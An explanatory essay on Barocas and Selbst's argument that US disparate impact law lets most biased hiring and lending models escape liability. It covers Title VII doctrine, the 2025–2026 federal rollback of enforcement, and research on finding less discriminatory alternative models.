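# Andrew Selbst on the limits of anti-discrimination law for algorithmic systems

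## What does Selbst claim, and what does US discrimination law require?

Andrew Selbst is a professor of law at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who studies how American law handles automated decisions. Employers, lenders, landlords and public agencies use statistical models to decide whom to interview, lend to or house. These models learn from records of past cases, called training data, and then score new people. If prejudice shaped the records, it can also shape the scores, even when nobody who built or bought the model meant any harm. Selbst's best-known argument is that US discrimination law often leaves people harmed by those scores without a remedy.

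Selbst's curriculum vitae lists degrees in physics and electrical engineering from MIT, about three years as a chip designer at Cirrus Logic and Analog Devices, and a 2011 law degree from Michigan. He clerked for two federal judges, practised communications law, and joined UCLA in 2020. In 2015 he and his co-author gave written testimony on their argument to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination, and in 2016 he presented the work to the Justice Department's housing lawyers.

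Selbst wrote *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) with Solon Barocas, a researcher at Microsoft and Cornell University. The *California Law Review* published the final version in 2016. The paper examines data mining, the practice of searching large sets of records for patterns that predict something a decision-maker cares about. Barocas and Selbst asked how a court would treat a biased hiring model under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans employment discrimination. They concluded that "some, if not most," discriminatory data mining would escape liability, because the law excuses practices that predict job performance and data mining is designed to find predictive patterns.

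The claim is limited to liability and leaves open how many models are biased. It rests on a reading of statutes, precedents and agency guidelines, not on a count of lawsuits won and lost. Barocas and Selbst work it out only for Title VII; they call the same result likely in other fields but don't show it. They write that Title VII "would appear to bless" data mining unless someone finds a "reasonably practical way" to show that the patterns it turns up are spurious.

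### Treatment and impact

US law has no general ban on discrimination. Congress legislated field by field: employment and federally funded programmes in 1964, housing in 1968, credit in 1974, and disability in 1990. Each statute lists its own protected classes, the groups against which it forbids discrimination. Title VII's list is race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. This approach leaves gaps. Ride-hailing companies, for example, can drop drivers because of passenger ratings that may well be biased without violating Title VII. The example comes from *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a textbook chapter that Barocas later wrote with two computer scientists. They conclude there that existing law "may be inadequate" for some types of discrimination by machine learning, a milder verdict than the one from 2016.

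An employer can violate Title VII in two ways. The first, disparate treatment, is treating people differently because of a protected trait. An employer can do this openly, with a rule that excludes women or a model that takes race as an input and lowers applicants' scores because of it, or covertly, by choosing a neutral-looking rule in order to keep a group out. The plaintiff has to prove either an explicit classification or an intent to discriminate.

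Disparate impact is the harm that a neutral rule does to a protected class. The law forbids it regardless of the employer's intent, unless the employer can justify the rule. The Supreme Court introduced the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both excluded Black workers at a higher rate than white workers. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled for the workers because Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation."

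Whether Congress really had done so is an old quarrel. Banks, Charles and colleagues, in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, an essay of September 2026, say that the doctrine entered employment law through this decision and not through the statute's text. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, in *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources*, points to wording from 1964 that forbids employers to classify workers in ways that "tend to deprive" them of opportunities, which does sound like a rule about effects. For Title VII the quarrel lost most of its force in 1991, when Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute. A case now runs in three steps:

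1. The plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. A lopsided workforce is not enough by itself.
2. The employer must then show business necessity, meaning that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity." In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989) the Supreme Court had left the burden of persuasion on the plaintiff at this point. Congress moved it to the employer two years later.
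3. If the employer succeeds, the burden returns to the plaintiff, who can still win by proving a less discriminatory alternative: another practice that serves the employer's purpose with less disparate impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

In a hypothetical case, an employer uses a model to choose among 1,000 applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. The model selects 150 people from group A and 90 from group B, so the selection rates are 30% and 18%. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.6. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978, contain a rule of thumb that the agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of disparate impact. To reach 0.8, the model would have had to select 30 more people from group B, for a total of 120, or 24%.

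Investigators use the four-fifths rule as a screen, but it does not define illegal discrimination. Ratios can vary widely in small samples, so courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. Here, the difference of 12 percentage points, with 500 applicants in each group, is about 4.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly once in 100,000 rounds of hiring. A statistically significant gap can also help a plaintiff when the selection rates satisfy the four-fifths rule. A federal appeals court accepted such a gap between racial groups in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a case about drug tests in the police department.

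Group B therefore gets past step one but has not yet won the case. The employer will answer with validation, which is statistical evidence that the model's scores predict or relate to job performance. If the judge accepts that evidence, group B has to come up with a better model.

Group B's claim would fail even earlier under the Constitution. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a case about a written test for police recruits in Washington, D.C., the Supreme Court held that a neutral rule does not violate the equal protection clause merely because it affects one race more heavily. The plaintiff must show that the rule had a discriminatory purpose. The clause also binds only governments. Anyone whom a model harms unintentionally therefore needs a statute to sue under, and that protection depends on Congress keeping the statute, agencies enforcing it, and courts interpreting it.

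### What is left in December 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact liability. President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025. According to Banks and colleagues, it directs agencies to drop disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", reconsider pending cases and consent decrees that depend on it, and explore whether federal law can override similar state laws. A president cannot repeal a statute by order, but he can keep his own agencies from enforcing it. The EEOC had already taken down its 2023 guidance on disparate impact in hiring algorithms in the administration's first days, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has since given up such cases too.

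In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the disparate impact provision from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers organisations with federal funding. The Supreme Court had held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private people cannot sue under the Title VI impact regulations, so only the government could enforce them. Someone unintentionally harmed by a police force's software can no longer rely on the Justice Department's grant conditions for help.

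The most detailed attack on the doctrine concerns employment law. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion requested by the EEOC's chair. Centrally, it argues that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who fear a lawsuit will adjust their decisions by race, which is itself discrimination. Its example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better on it. To avoid this, the office would limit Title VII to practices that show "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination."

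It tightens each of the three steps. Plaintiffs must plead and prove that the specific practice, and nothing else, caused the disparity. Employers need only show that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. An alternative must work as well as the practice, taking cost into account, and the employer wins if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. In the invented example, group B would have almost no case.

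The second change is the hardest to reconcile with precedent. The Office of Legal Counsel presumes that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements are job related, but these are roughly the practices over which Duke Power lost in *Griggs*. The Office replies that *Griggs* was a case of likely intent, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. That may be accurate history, but the Supreme Court decided the case on the basis that there was no intent, and Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute twenty years later, aware of that decision.

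Barocas and Selbst thought the Uniform Guidelines were too easy on predictive models, because building a model to find correlations with job outcomes already produces much of its justification. The Office of Legal Counsel thinks the same Guidelines are far too hard on employers, and complains that each validation study requires between 19 and 34 "essential" items of paperwork. If courts adopted the Office's view, a model could pass with hardly any validation, which would strengthen Barocas and Selbst's 2016 claim.

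Three days later, on June 12, the office issued a second opinion, on credit. It concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no disparate impact liability, whereas it had only narrowed the doctrine under Title VII.

The Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, appear to be still in force, though probably not for long. The Office of Legal Counsel called them unlawful but described them as "still in effect today." Fifteen days later, the White House's regulatory office renewed their recordkeeping requirements, unchanged, until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) then removed them from the rules for the government's own hiring, effective July 31. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* describes the practical effect on private employers as limited. Constangy's *The Big Ten* reports that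 the EEOC's regulatory agenda includes a final rule to rescind the Guidelines and a separate proposal to end the recordkeeping. By October the rescission had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but the EEOC does not seem to have issued a final rule by early December.

Plaintiffs could still bring cases without the four-fifths rule, since the statute and the significance tests would remain. Losing the records would hurt them more, because Group B can compare 30% with 18% only if someone counted who applied. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reported that the EEOC also voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending the annual reports in which companies with 100 or more employees count their workers by sex, race and job category. Those reports cover employees,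 not applicants, so they cannot prove a case against a hiring model, but they can suggest where to look.

None of this amends Title VII. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims survive the June opinion, and the law firm Epstein Becker Green, in *The Death of Disparate Impact*, adds that the opinion binds only the EEOC, which requested it. Workers still face a considerable practical loss. They must file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but the agency has stopped investigating disparate impact, so they now have to find the evidence without its help. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when it began applying existing law to hiring software, still counts that law among the few tools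 available until Congress passes new laws.

People are bringing disparate impact claims. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing a maker of hiring software, and in May 2025 a federal court in California let them proceed as a group on claims of age discrimination. Age discrimination has its own statute, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left alone. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that tenants can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. States also enforce their own laws. Less than three months after the executive order, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with a student lender, partly over its use of AI.

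The courts could still close these routes. Banks and colleagues regard the Supreme Court as a longer-lasting threat than the administration. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), the Court moved the Voting Rights Act's test of discriminatory results, which Congress added in 1982, a long way back towards a test of intent. The Office of Legal Counsel used *Callais* as its model for Title VII. The Court has not made that change for employment. Until it does, judges in private suits still apply the 1991 statute, which requires the employer to prove business necessity.

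## Why would the rules on intent and impact let most biased models pass?

The bias Barocas and Selbst describe usually enters a model unintentionally, so the rules on intent rarely apply. They expect most plaintiffs to lose on business necessity, because models with this bias still tend to pass the statistical checks employers use to justify a disparate impact.

### Five ways to disadvantage a protected class

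In the 2016 article, Barocas and Selbst trace the bias to the steps people take to build a model. An employer who wants a model to identify good employees must first define "good employee" as something measurable, called the target variable. Barocas and Selbst mention higher sales, shorter production time and longer tenure, and each can favour different people. Suppose a shop chooses tenure, and women there have tended to leave sooner because the shifts are unpredictable and they do most of the childcare. The model will give women lower scores, including some who would have sold the most. If the shop used annual reviews instead, the model would predict what supervisors write about people, which may differ from how well those people work.

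Training data can also reflect past prejudice. If a firm's managers used to reject graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on their decisions may learn to do the same, as Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the EEOC in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*. The records may also contain too few people from some group. If a firm has only a handful of older employees, and the best of them have different backgrounds from the best young ones, the model will mostly learn what a good young employee looks like. Even when the records are accurate, women may perform worse in a workplace that is hostile to them, and a model will treat that as a fact about women rather than about the workplace.

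The employer then chooses the model's features, which are the facts about each applicant that it uses. A common feature is the reputation of the applicant's university, which may reveal very little about job skills. Members of some protected classes graduate from famous universities at lower rates, so an employer whose model relies on reputation will overlook more of the capable applicants from those classes. More detailed information would help, but it costs money to collect, while the university's name is already on every CV.

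A proxy can disadvantage a racial group even when it predicts accurately. Evolv, a company that predicted how soon employees would quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of its best predictors. Because housing in American cities is segregated, that distance can also be highly correlated with race, so Evolv left it out. But according to notes that an employment-testing blog added to excerpts from Barocas and Selbst's 2014 draft, Kenexa, a testing company owned by IBM, asked applicants for call-centre and fast-food jobs about their commute. The options ranged from less than 10 minutes to more than 45, and longer commutes received lower scores.

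Masking is deliberate discrimination hidden behind facts that seem harmless. An employer who wants to keep out Black applicants could base the hiring rule on facts that predict race, such as what people like on Facebook. In 2015, people who feared that big data would lead to discrimination worried most about masking. Barocas and Selbst thought it less pressing than unintended discrimination, because ordinary job discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer gains little by going to the trouble of masking it.

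### What the rules on intent catch

Disparate treatment covers little beyond explicit classification and, if the plaintiff can prove it, masking. The managers who turned away graduates of historically Black colleges may have broken the law at the time, but an employer who later trains a model on their files may not know what the files contain. In *Discrimination by Database*, a review of the draft article, Grimmelmann (2014) wrote that "individual acts of invidious discrimination dissolve into the dataset."

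Banning race and sex as inputs does not help much either. The law professor Pauline Kim (2017) explains in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* that other facts in a large dataset can stand in for race and sex, and that removing these two inputs sometimes makes the bias worse. Statisticians call this problem omitted variable bias. For example, a two-year gap in a CV might predict poor work among men but nothing among women, who mostly spent the time raising children. A model without sex as an input will average the two patterns and penalise women for something that is true only of men. Including sex could fix this, but the rule on explicit classification would forbid it.

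An employer who learns of the disparity and keeps using the model is a harder case, but is usually not liable for intentional discrimination. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for state jobs, although nearly all veterans were men and the legislature knew it. The Court held that discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" the effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but judges think about intent under Title VII in much the same way. An employer who keeps a model because it predicts sales, and regrets its effect on group B, has not treated anyone differently because of race. An employer who keeps it because he likes that effect has, but an outsider would see no difference between the two.

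### Why validation is a low bar

The remaining legal theory is disparate impact. In the hypothetical case, the model selected 30% of group A and 18% of group B, so the employer now has to justify using it.

The judge would begin with the target variable, which is the outcome the model predicts. If that outcome has nothing to do with the job, the employer's defence fails, however accurate the model is. Barocas and Selbst give the example of a job for which a criminal record is irrelevant. An employer could hardly justify rejecting a candidate for that job because a search for her name brings up an advertisement that hints at an arrest. But most employers will choose a target like sales or tenure, which few judges would call irrelevant.

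The employer must then validate the model. If the model predicts performance directly, the Uniform Guidelines require evidence that its scores are significantly correlated with important elements of the work. If it predicts a trait such as honesty, the employer must show both that the scores track honesty and that honesty matters in the job. Courts differ on how strong the link must be, and some ask only for a "manifest relationship" between the trait and the job. Barocas and Selbst conclude that "if a test is predictive, it need not be perfect."

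The drafters of the Guidelines had written exams in mind. A psychologist would start from a theory about which skills a job needed, write questions to measure them, and then check whether people who scored well also did well at work, which could prove the theory wrong. Data mining uses no such theory. Software searches the records for anything that correlates with job ratings, and the employer then offers the correlation as the justification. Kim calls a test that accepts this justification "tautological", because any reasonably constructed model would pass it.

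Suppose the employer scores 400 past employees and compares the scores with their job ratings. The correlation is 0.10, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If scores and ratings were unrelated, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur slightly less than one time in twenty, so the result meets the 0.05 significance level that the Guidelines generally require. Yet the scores explain only 1% of the variation in ratings (0.10 squared). If scores and ratings follow bell curves, about 106 of the 200 people with above-average scores will have above-average ratings, and so will about 94 of the 200 with below-average scores. Splitting the employees into two groups by coin toss would put about 100 people with above-average ratings in each.

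Large employers can pass a significance test even more easily. With 10,000 employees, a correlation of 0.02 is statistically significant, even though it explains only 0.04% of the variation. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, a law review article on hiring algorithms, proposes that courts replace significance tests with flexible tests of reasonableness, because significance has "low practical value" when there is so much data.

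The Guidelines are a little stricter than this suggests. Under them, a low correlation from a large study will get "close review" if the procedure has a large adverse impact, and group B's lawyers would certainly cite that passage. But the Guidelines set no minimum correlation, and the EEOC is preparing to rescind them.

Some judges ignore the Guidelines and rely on common sense. Barocas and Selbst thought this might help plaintiffs, because data mining turns up odd predictors. Kim mentions a study in which employees who had installed a new web browser, instead of using the one that came with the computer, stayed longer in their jobs, and nobody knows why. A judge who wanted a reason might reject a model built on that correlation, however statistically significant it was.

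### "Too good" and "not good enough"

In their 2015 testimony, Barocas and Selbst say a discriminatory model may score group B lower either because it is "too good" or because it is "not good enough". A court can do different things about each.

Suppose the model relies on commuting distance, and people with long commutes do quit sooner. This model is "too good". Members of group B lose jobs because they live further away, and the predictions about them are right. Validation tests accuracy, so it cannot help them. The court can then only decide whether staying in the job matters enough to justify the harm, and as Kim notes, courts tend to defer to employers about what a job requires. Kim suggests that the employer could offer flexible hours or public transport passes, which might keep distant workers from quitting and so make the prediction less accurate. But a lawsuit about how the employer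 selects people puts little pressure on it to make such changes.

Suppose instead that commuting is irrelevant and supervisors have been unfairly marking down group B's work. This model is "not good enough". In theory the law can deal with it, because a bad enough model would fail validation, and a repaired one would be a less discriminatory alternative. But the employer validates the model against ratings from the same supervisors. A model that has learned their prejudice correlates better with those ratings than a fair model would. As Barocas and Selbst put it, "standard tests of validity will report good performance." Testing the model on employees left out of its training data can catch patterns that arose by chance, but it does not catch this bias, because the same supervisors rated those employees too.

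A court may see the disparity but be unable to tell what causes it. Barocas and Selbst found it hard to imagine a judge rejecting a statistically valid model when the cause is unclear. Employers also buy many models ready-made from vendors, and they cannot fix a model without access to its software.

A stricter standard of necessity would catch the faulty models. One federal appeals court adopted something close to it in *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), a case about a running test for transit police in Philadelphia that most women failed. The court held that the cutoff had to reflect the minimum qualifications for doing the job successfully. The transit authority eventually met that standard, since an officer may well need a certain level of fitness to chase a suspect. A predictive model could almost never meet it, because it ranks people by how likely they are to do well, and many people with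 low scores would do fine. A short commute, for example, is not a minimum requirement for answering telephones.

Barocas and Selbst therefore told the EEOC that only a standard this strict would ensure that courts reject faulty models, and that it would "all but halt the use of data mining entirely." They did not want that outcome, because human recruiters are biased too and they hoped that models, used with care, would reduce discrimination.

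### Two ideas of discrimination

For Barocas and Selbst, keeping the model and correcting its results, for instance by adding points to group B's scores, raises an old disagreement about what discrimination law is for. Supporters of anticlassification hold that employers should not sort people by race or sex for any purpose. Supporters of antisubordination hold that the law should end the lower standing of groups that have long been worse off, even if employers must take account of race to do it.

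Supporters of anticlassification and antisubordination both object when a bigot refuses to hire Black applicants, but they disagree about the accurate model with the commuting data. The model treats two people with the same commute alike, so a supporter of anticlassification sees nothing wrong with it and objects to the extra points. A supporter of antisubordination takes the opposite view of both. Congress sided with anticlassification on this question in 1991, when it forbade employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests by race or sex. The same act wrote disparate impact into Title VII, so the statute contains both ideas.

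Cleaning the training data would avoid the ban on adjusting scores, but Barocas and Selbst think there is often no obvious way to do it. Nobody has a record of the ratings that group B would have received from fair supervisors. They conclude that the problem requires "a wholesale reexamination" of what discrimination and fairness mean, which would be hard for a judge to undertake while deciding a hiring dispute.

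### Could judges do more with the law they have?

Kim expressly rejects the conclusion that Title VII would appear to permit biased models. She starts from section 703(a)(2), which since 1964 has barred employers from classifying workers in ways that "tend to deprive" them of opportunities. A hiring model classifies people, and Kim argues that the section bans what she calls classification bias, which is the use of a classification scheme that worsens inequality between protected groups, whatever the employer intended. Congress put the disparate impact test in a new subsection in 1991 and left 703(a)(2) unchanged, so Kim believes the older wording may have independent legal force.

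On Kim's reading, a correlation would no longer be enough to justify using a model. The employer would have to show that errors, gaps or prejudice in the data do not bias the model, and that it measures something meaningful. Plaintiffs would not have to find the flaw themselves, which Kim considers daunting for even the richest of them. An employer who could not explain what drives the scores could not defend them with statistics alone.

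In return, Kim would let employers defend a biased model by showing that the whole selection process that included it had a fair outcome. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). In that case, a written exam had disproportionately screened out Black employees, but the employer ultimately promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white candidates.

If courts accepted all this, most of the "not good enough" models would be open to legal challenge. The outcome is less certain for models that rely on an accurate proxy. Kim says that once an employer has ruled out statistical bias, whether the model is lawful depends on whether the employer's reason for using it is legitimate, which people can at least debate if they know what the model measures. She also worries that strict liability would discourage employers from testing their models for bias, or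 from using them at all.

The statute is the weak point in Kim's reading. The 1991 subsection provides that a plaintiff establishes a violation based on disparate impact "only if" the case meets its terms, and the Supreme Court has since traced disparate impact to 703(a)(2) itself. An employer would reply that classification bias is just disparate impact, and that the same business necessity defence applies. A Supreme Court that has just narrowed the Voting Rights Act seems unlikely to prefer Kim's reading. Kim also disagrees with Barocas and Selbst less than it sounds, since she agrees that existing doctrine would fail if applied mechanically.

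*Incomprehensible Discrimination* is a more modest reply, written as a fictional court opinion. The police department of Zootopia, the animal city from the Disney film, scores recruits from 0 to 250 with a model that predicts their performance after five years. The model works, but it has a disparate impact and nobody can say why many of its factors matter. The court requires the department to explain why the scores predict good policing, and does not accept a correlation as an explanation. This requires a more demanding idea of "job related" but no new reading of the statute. An employer can still win, however, when it has a simple explanation to give, such as a long commute.

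Thomas Nachbar (2021) defends existing law more broadly in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*. He argues that biased software closely resembles the institutional discrimination that discrimination law has long dealt with, and that courts can hold its users to account without seeing inside it. He is right that a plaintiff can prove a disparate impact from the results alone, so secret code does not by itself put an employer beyond the law. But the main difficulty Barocas and Selbst identify comes later, when the employer produces a validation study. Group B can hardly show that biased ratings inflated the correlation if it cannot examine the ratings.

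A bolder reply would be that algorithms ought to make discrimination easier to prove. An algorithm applies the same procedure every time, anyone with access can run it again, and a plaintiff can identify it as the particular practice that caused the harm. If that is right, plaintiffs are held back by a lack of data rather than by the law. Human decisions are harder to test, because nobody can ask a recruiter to judge the same 1,000 applicants again with the addresses removed. In *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) observe that the ambiguity of human decisions often makes it "extraordinarily hard" to know whether anyone has discriminated at all.

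If group B had the model and the applications, it could do that and learn how much of the gap between 30% and 18% comes from commuting distance. This would be better evidence for the first step of a disparate impact case than most plaintiffs have had. Access would also help with biased ratings if the court ordered the employer to hand over the training data too. But the employer can rerun its validation study just as easily. If people with long commutes do quit sooner, the study will give the same result, and group B will need to find a better model.

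## Why is a less discriminatory alternative hard to prove?

Even if the employer validates its model, group B can win by proving that there is a less discriminatory alternative the employer "refuses" to adopt. When a model is faulty, the obvious alternative is the same model with the fault repaired. In their 2015 testimony to the EEOC, Barocas and Selbst said this argument was more likely to lead to liability than a failed validation, but explained why it would usually fail too.

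### Repairing the model

A plaintiff who wants the employer to repair a model has to say what is wrong with it. Suppose supervisors have been underrating group B's work. The plaintiff would need fair ratings to compare with the biased ones to prove that from the records, and no fair ratings exist. A repaired model would also match the biased ratings less closely, so it would look worse on the employer's test.

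Sometimes the problem is too little data about one group. The shortage may be hard to detect, and its cause may be unclear even when the shortage is obvious. The employer may have recruited elsewhere, rejected the group's applicants, or treated members of the group so badly that they left. Each cause would require a different remedy. Barocas and Selbst could not imagine a court finding that an employer had refused an "unidentifiable alternative employment practice."

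Title VII also requires that the employer "refuses" to adopt the alternative, but it does not specify when the employer must have had the chance to do so. An employer that first sees the repaired model in court can reply that it never refused anything. An employer that bought its software from a vendor may be unable to change it. It must then choose between keeping the product and giving up data analysis, and Barocas and Selbst thought it would be difficult to call keeping the product a refusal.

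Their 2016 article does include a successful repair. In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), a county on Long Island had agreed with the Justice Department to develop a fairer police exam. Candidates took a 25-part exam. The designers then compared ways of scoring it and counted only nine parts, which reduced the impact on Black candidates and still predicted job performance. Unsuccessful candidates sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the rescoring, partly because the county had scored everyone's exam the same way.

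The people who found that repair worked for the county's side, had access to all the answers, and were legally obligated to reduce the impact. A plaintiff has to find a repair from outside, against an employer that would prefer none existed. *Ricci*, the New Haven firefighters' case, has since made such repairs riskier for employers. An employer that throws out test results because of their racial pattern now needs a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping them would make it liable.

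### What group B would have to find

Suppose a better model exists that also selects 240 of the 1,000 applicants, but with 130 from group A and 110 from group B. The selection rates are 26% and 22%, and their ratio of 0.85 satisfies the four-fifths rule. The remaining gap of four percentage points is about 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly one round of hiring in seven.

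To find this model, group B's expert would need the 1,000 applications, with each applicant's group, and the records of past employees used to train the employer's model. The expert would also need the employer's model, or at least its error rates. The employer holds most of this, and group B can demand it only once a lawsuit is under way. Nobody knows how the 760 rejected applicants would have done in the job, so both sides have to compare the models on people the employer did hire.

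Suppose the employer's model and the alternative are tested on 1,000 past employees whose records were not used to train either model. The employer's model classifies 710 of them correctly and the alternative 704. The models disagree about 100 people, of whom the employer's model classifies 53 correctly and the alternative 47. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives a split at least that uneven more than half the time, so the test gives little reason to think the employer's model is more accurate.

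It is unclear whether a court would accept the six extra mistakes. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) traces the uncertainty to June 1989, when the Supreme Court said in *Wards Cove* that an alternative must be "equally as effective" as the employer's practice, taking cost into account. Congress rejected that ruling in 1991 but wrote no standard of its own. It told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the decision, when hardly any such law existed.

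Courts have since disagreed about how effective an alternative must be. Some still require an "equally effective" one, while others accept one that is "comparably" effective or of "substantially equal validity." The Uniform Guidelines also use "substantially." Black, Koepke and colleagues think comparable performance is the better reading because Congress repudiated *Wards Cove*. On that reading, 704 should be close enough to 710. A judge who requires strict equality could reject the alternative, and under the Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion, the employer would win as long as the point was reasonably debatable.

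The law is just as unsettled on how much an alternative may cost. An appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971) that employers may have to bear some administrative expense, but later courts have rejected expensive alternatives. This matters for any fix that requires collecting more information about applicants. Courts also want evidence that the alternative would work. In *Johnson v. City of Memphis* (2014), the plaintiffs proposed simulations in place of other practical tests, but lost on this issue because they had no data showing that simulations were equally valid and less discriminatory.

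### Many models, equally accurate

Barocas and Selbst assumed that a plaintiff would have to identify what is wrong with the employer's model. Later work in computer science suggests that the plaintiff could instead produce a less discriminatory model that performs as well.

Less discriminatory alternatives can exist because many models can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual people, which is called model multiplicity. Suppose a model classifies ten people and gets one wrong. The mistake could fall on any of the ten, so there are ten equally accurate sets of predictions. With two mistakes there are 45. Two equally accurate models can have different impacts if one's mistakes fall mostly on capable members of group B and the other's fall evenly on both groups. Developers arrive at different models through ordinary choices, such as which facts to include or how many times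 the software goes through the training data. In a footnote to their testimony, Barocas and Selbst had already made a similar suggestion, that employers could try out several definitions of a good employee because there are endless ways to make sound hiring decisions.

Black, Koepke and colleagues, who include Barocas and Pauline Kim, conclude that a less discriminatory algorithm "almost always exists" when a model has a disparate impact. The counting argument shows only that a fairer set of predictions is possible, and a developer still has to produce those predictions using only what is known about the applicants. Black and colleagues do have a practical example in Upstart, an online lender that let an independent monitor test its model after civil rights groups complained. The monitor found a disparate impact on Black borrowers and several models that reduced it while performing comparably.

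Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) ran a more systematic test in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*. They used three public datasets, two about credit and one about income, which lenders sometimes predict when an applicant has no credit history. They trained two common types of model on each dataset under three sets of lending conditions, for a total of 18 models to audit. Their software then searched all linear models, which add up weighted facts about an applicant, for the one with the smallest gap between groups in wrongful denials. A wrongful denial means turning down someone who would have repaid. The alternative could deny no more good borrowers and approve no more bad ones than the original, with half a percentage point of leeway for one type of model.

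The search found an alternative in all 18 audits. In one audit, of 10,459 credit records, the gap between people with short and long credit histories fell from 13.9 percentage points to 3.3. A short credit history is not a protected trait, but lenders use it as a stand-in for several traits that are. When Gillis and colleagues tested the alternatives on new data, the gap was still smaller in 15 of the 18 audits.

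The error rates held up less well on the fresh data, where only two of the 18 alternatives matched or beat the original on both kinds of error. In the audit with the large reduction, each error rate rose by about one point, which a court might accept. In an audit on a German dataset of 1,000 people, the share of bad borrowers who got a loan rose from 34% to 62%, which no court would consider comparable to the original.

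Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, used a less demanding method. They retrained a model up to 100 times, either on slightly different samples of the same data or from a different random starting point, and kept the version with the smallest gap in selection rates. On US income records, this reduced the gap for every type of model they tried, by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points. The most accurate type performed slightly better afterwards, though another type performed worse. On the German data, they found no significant reduction. Both teams relied on the same two datasets, and neither dataset is about hiring, so there is little evidence that an employer could do the same.

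### How far a search can go

Employers sometimes argue that a fairer model must be less accurate when groups differ in how they perform. Laufer and colleagues worked out when that is true. Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from each of two groups, and 300 people in group A and 250 in group B would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those people, so its approval rates are 60% and 50%. The cheapest way to equalise the rates is to turn away 50 people in group A who would repay, which lowers the share of such applicants approved across both groups from 100% to about 91%.

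One way to score a model is to subtract the share of bad borrowers it approves from the share of good borrowers it approves. A model that approves 70% of good borrowers and 30% of bad ones scores 0.40. A perfect model scores 1, and the best model with equal approval rates across groups scores about 0.91. A lender whose model scores below 0.91 could, in principle, equalize approval rates without lowering its score. Unequal repayment rates therefore do not prove that a disparity is unavoidable. But the calculation assumes we already know who will repay, so it does not give the plaintiff a model to show the judge.

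Employers may also argue that searching for a less discriminatory model is too hard. Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means no known method does it quickly in every case. They also proved that a company with full information about the applicants can quickly get very close. If the law required an alternative to be better by some small minimum amount, employers could not use the difficulty of finding the best model as an excuse.

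The more serious limit is evidence, because a plaintiff who has all the employer's data can nearly always build a model that beats the employer's on those data. An absurd model could do so by memorising which past employees did well, and then pick the same share of each group from the 1,000 applicants. It would look perfect in court but could not predict how well the next applicant would do. Developers guard against this by testing a model on records it has not seen, but by the time of a trial the plaintiff's expert may have seen everything. A real case may therefore have no equivalent of the example's 1,000 unseen employees. A judge could have a neutral expert hold some records back, but would have to arrange this before the plaintiff's expert saw them.

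Laufer and colleagues argue that without unseen records, numbers alone cannot show whether a model counts as an alternative. The judge has to decide whether it is reasonable to expect the model to work on future applicants. That expectation is easier to defend for a model of the same type as the employer's than for a much more complicated one.

### Who should have to search?

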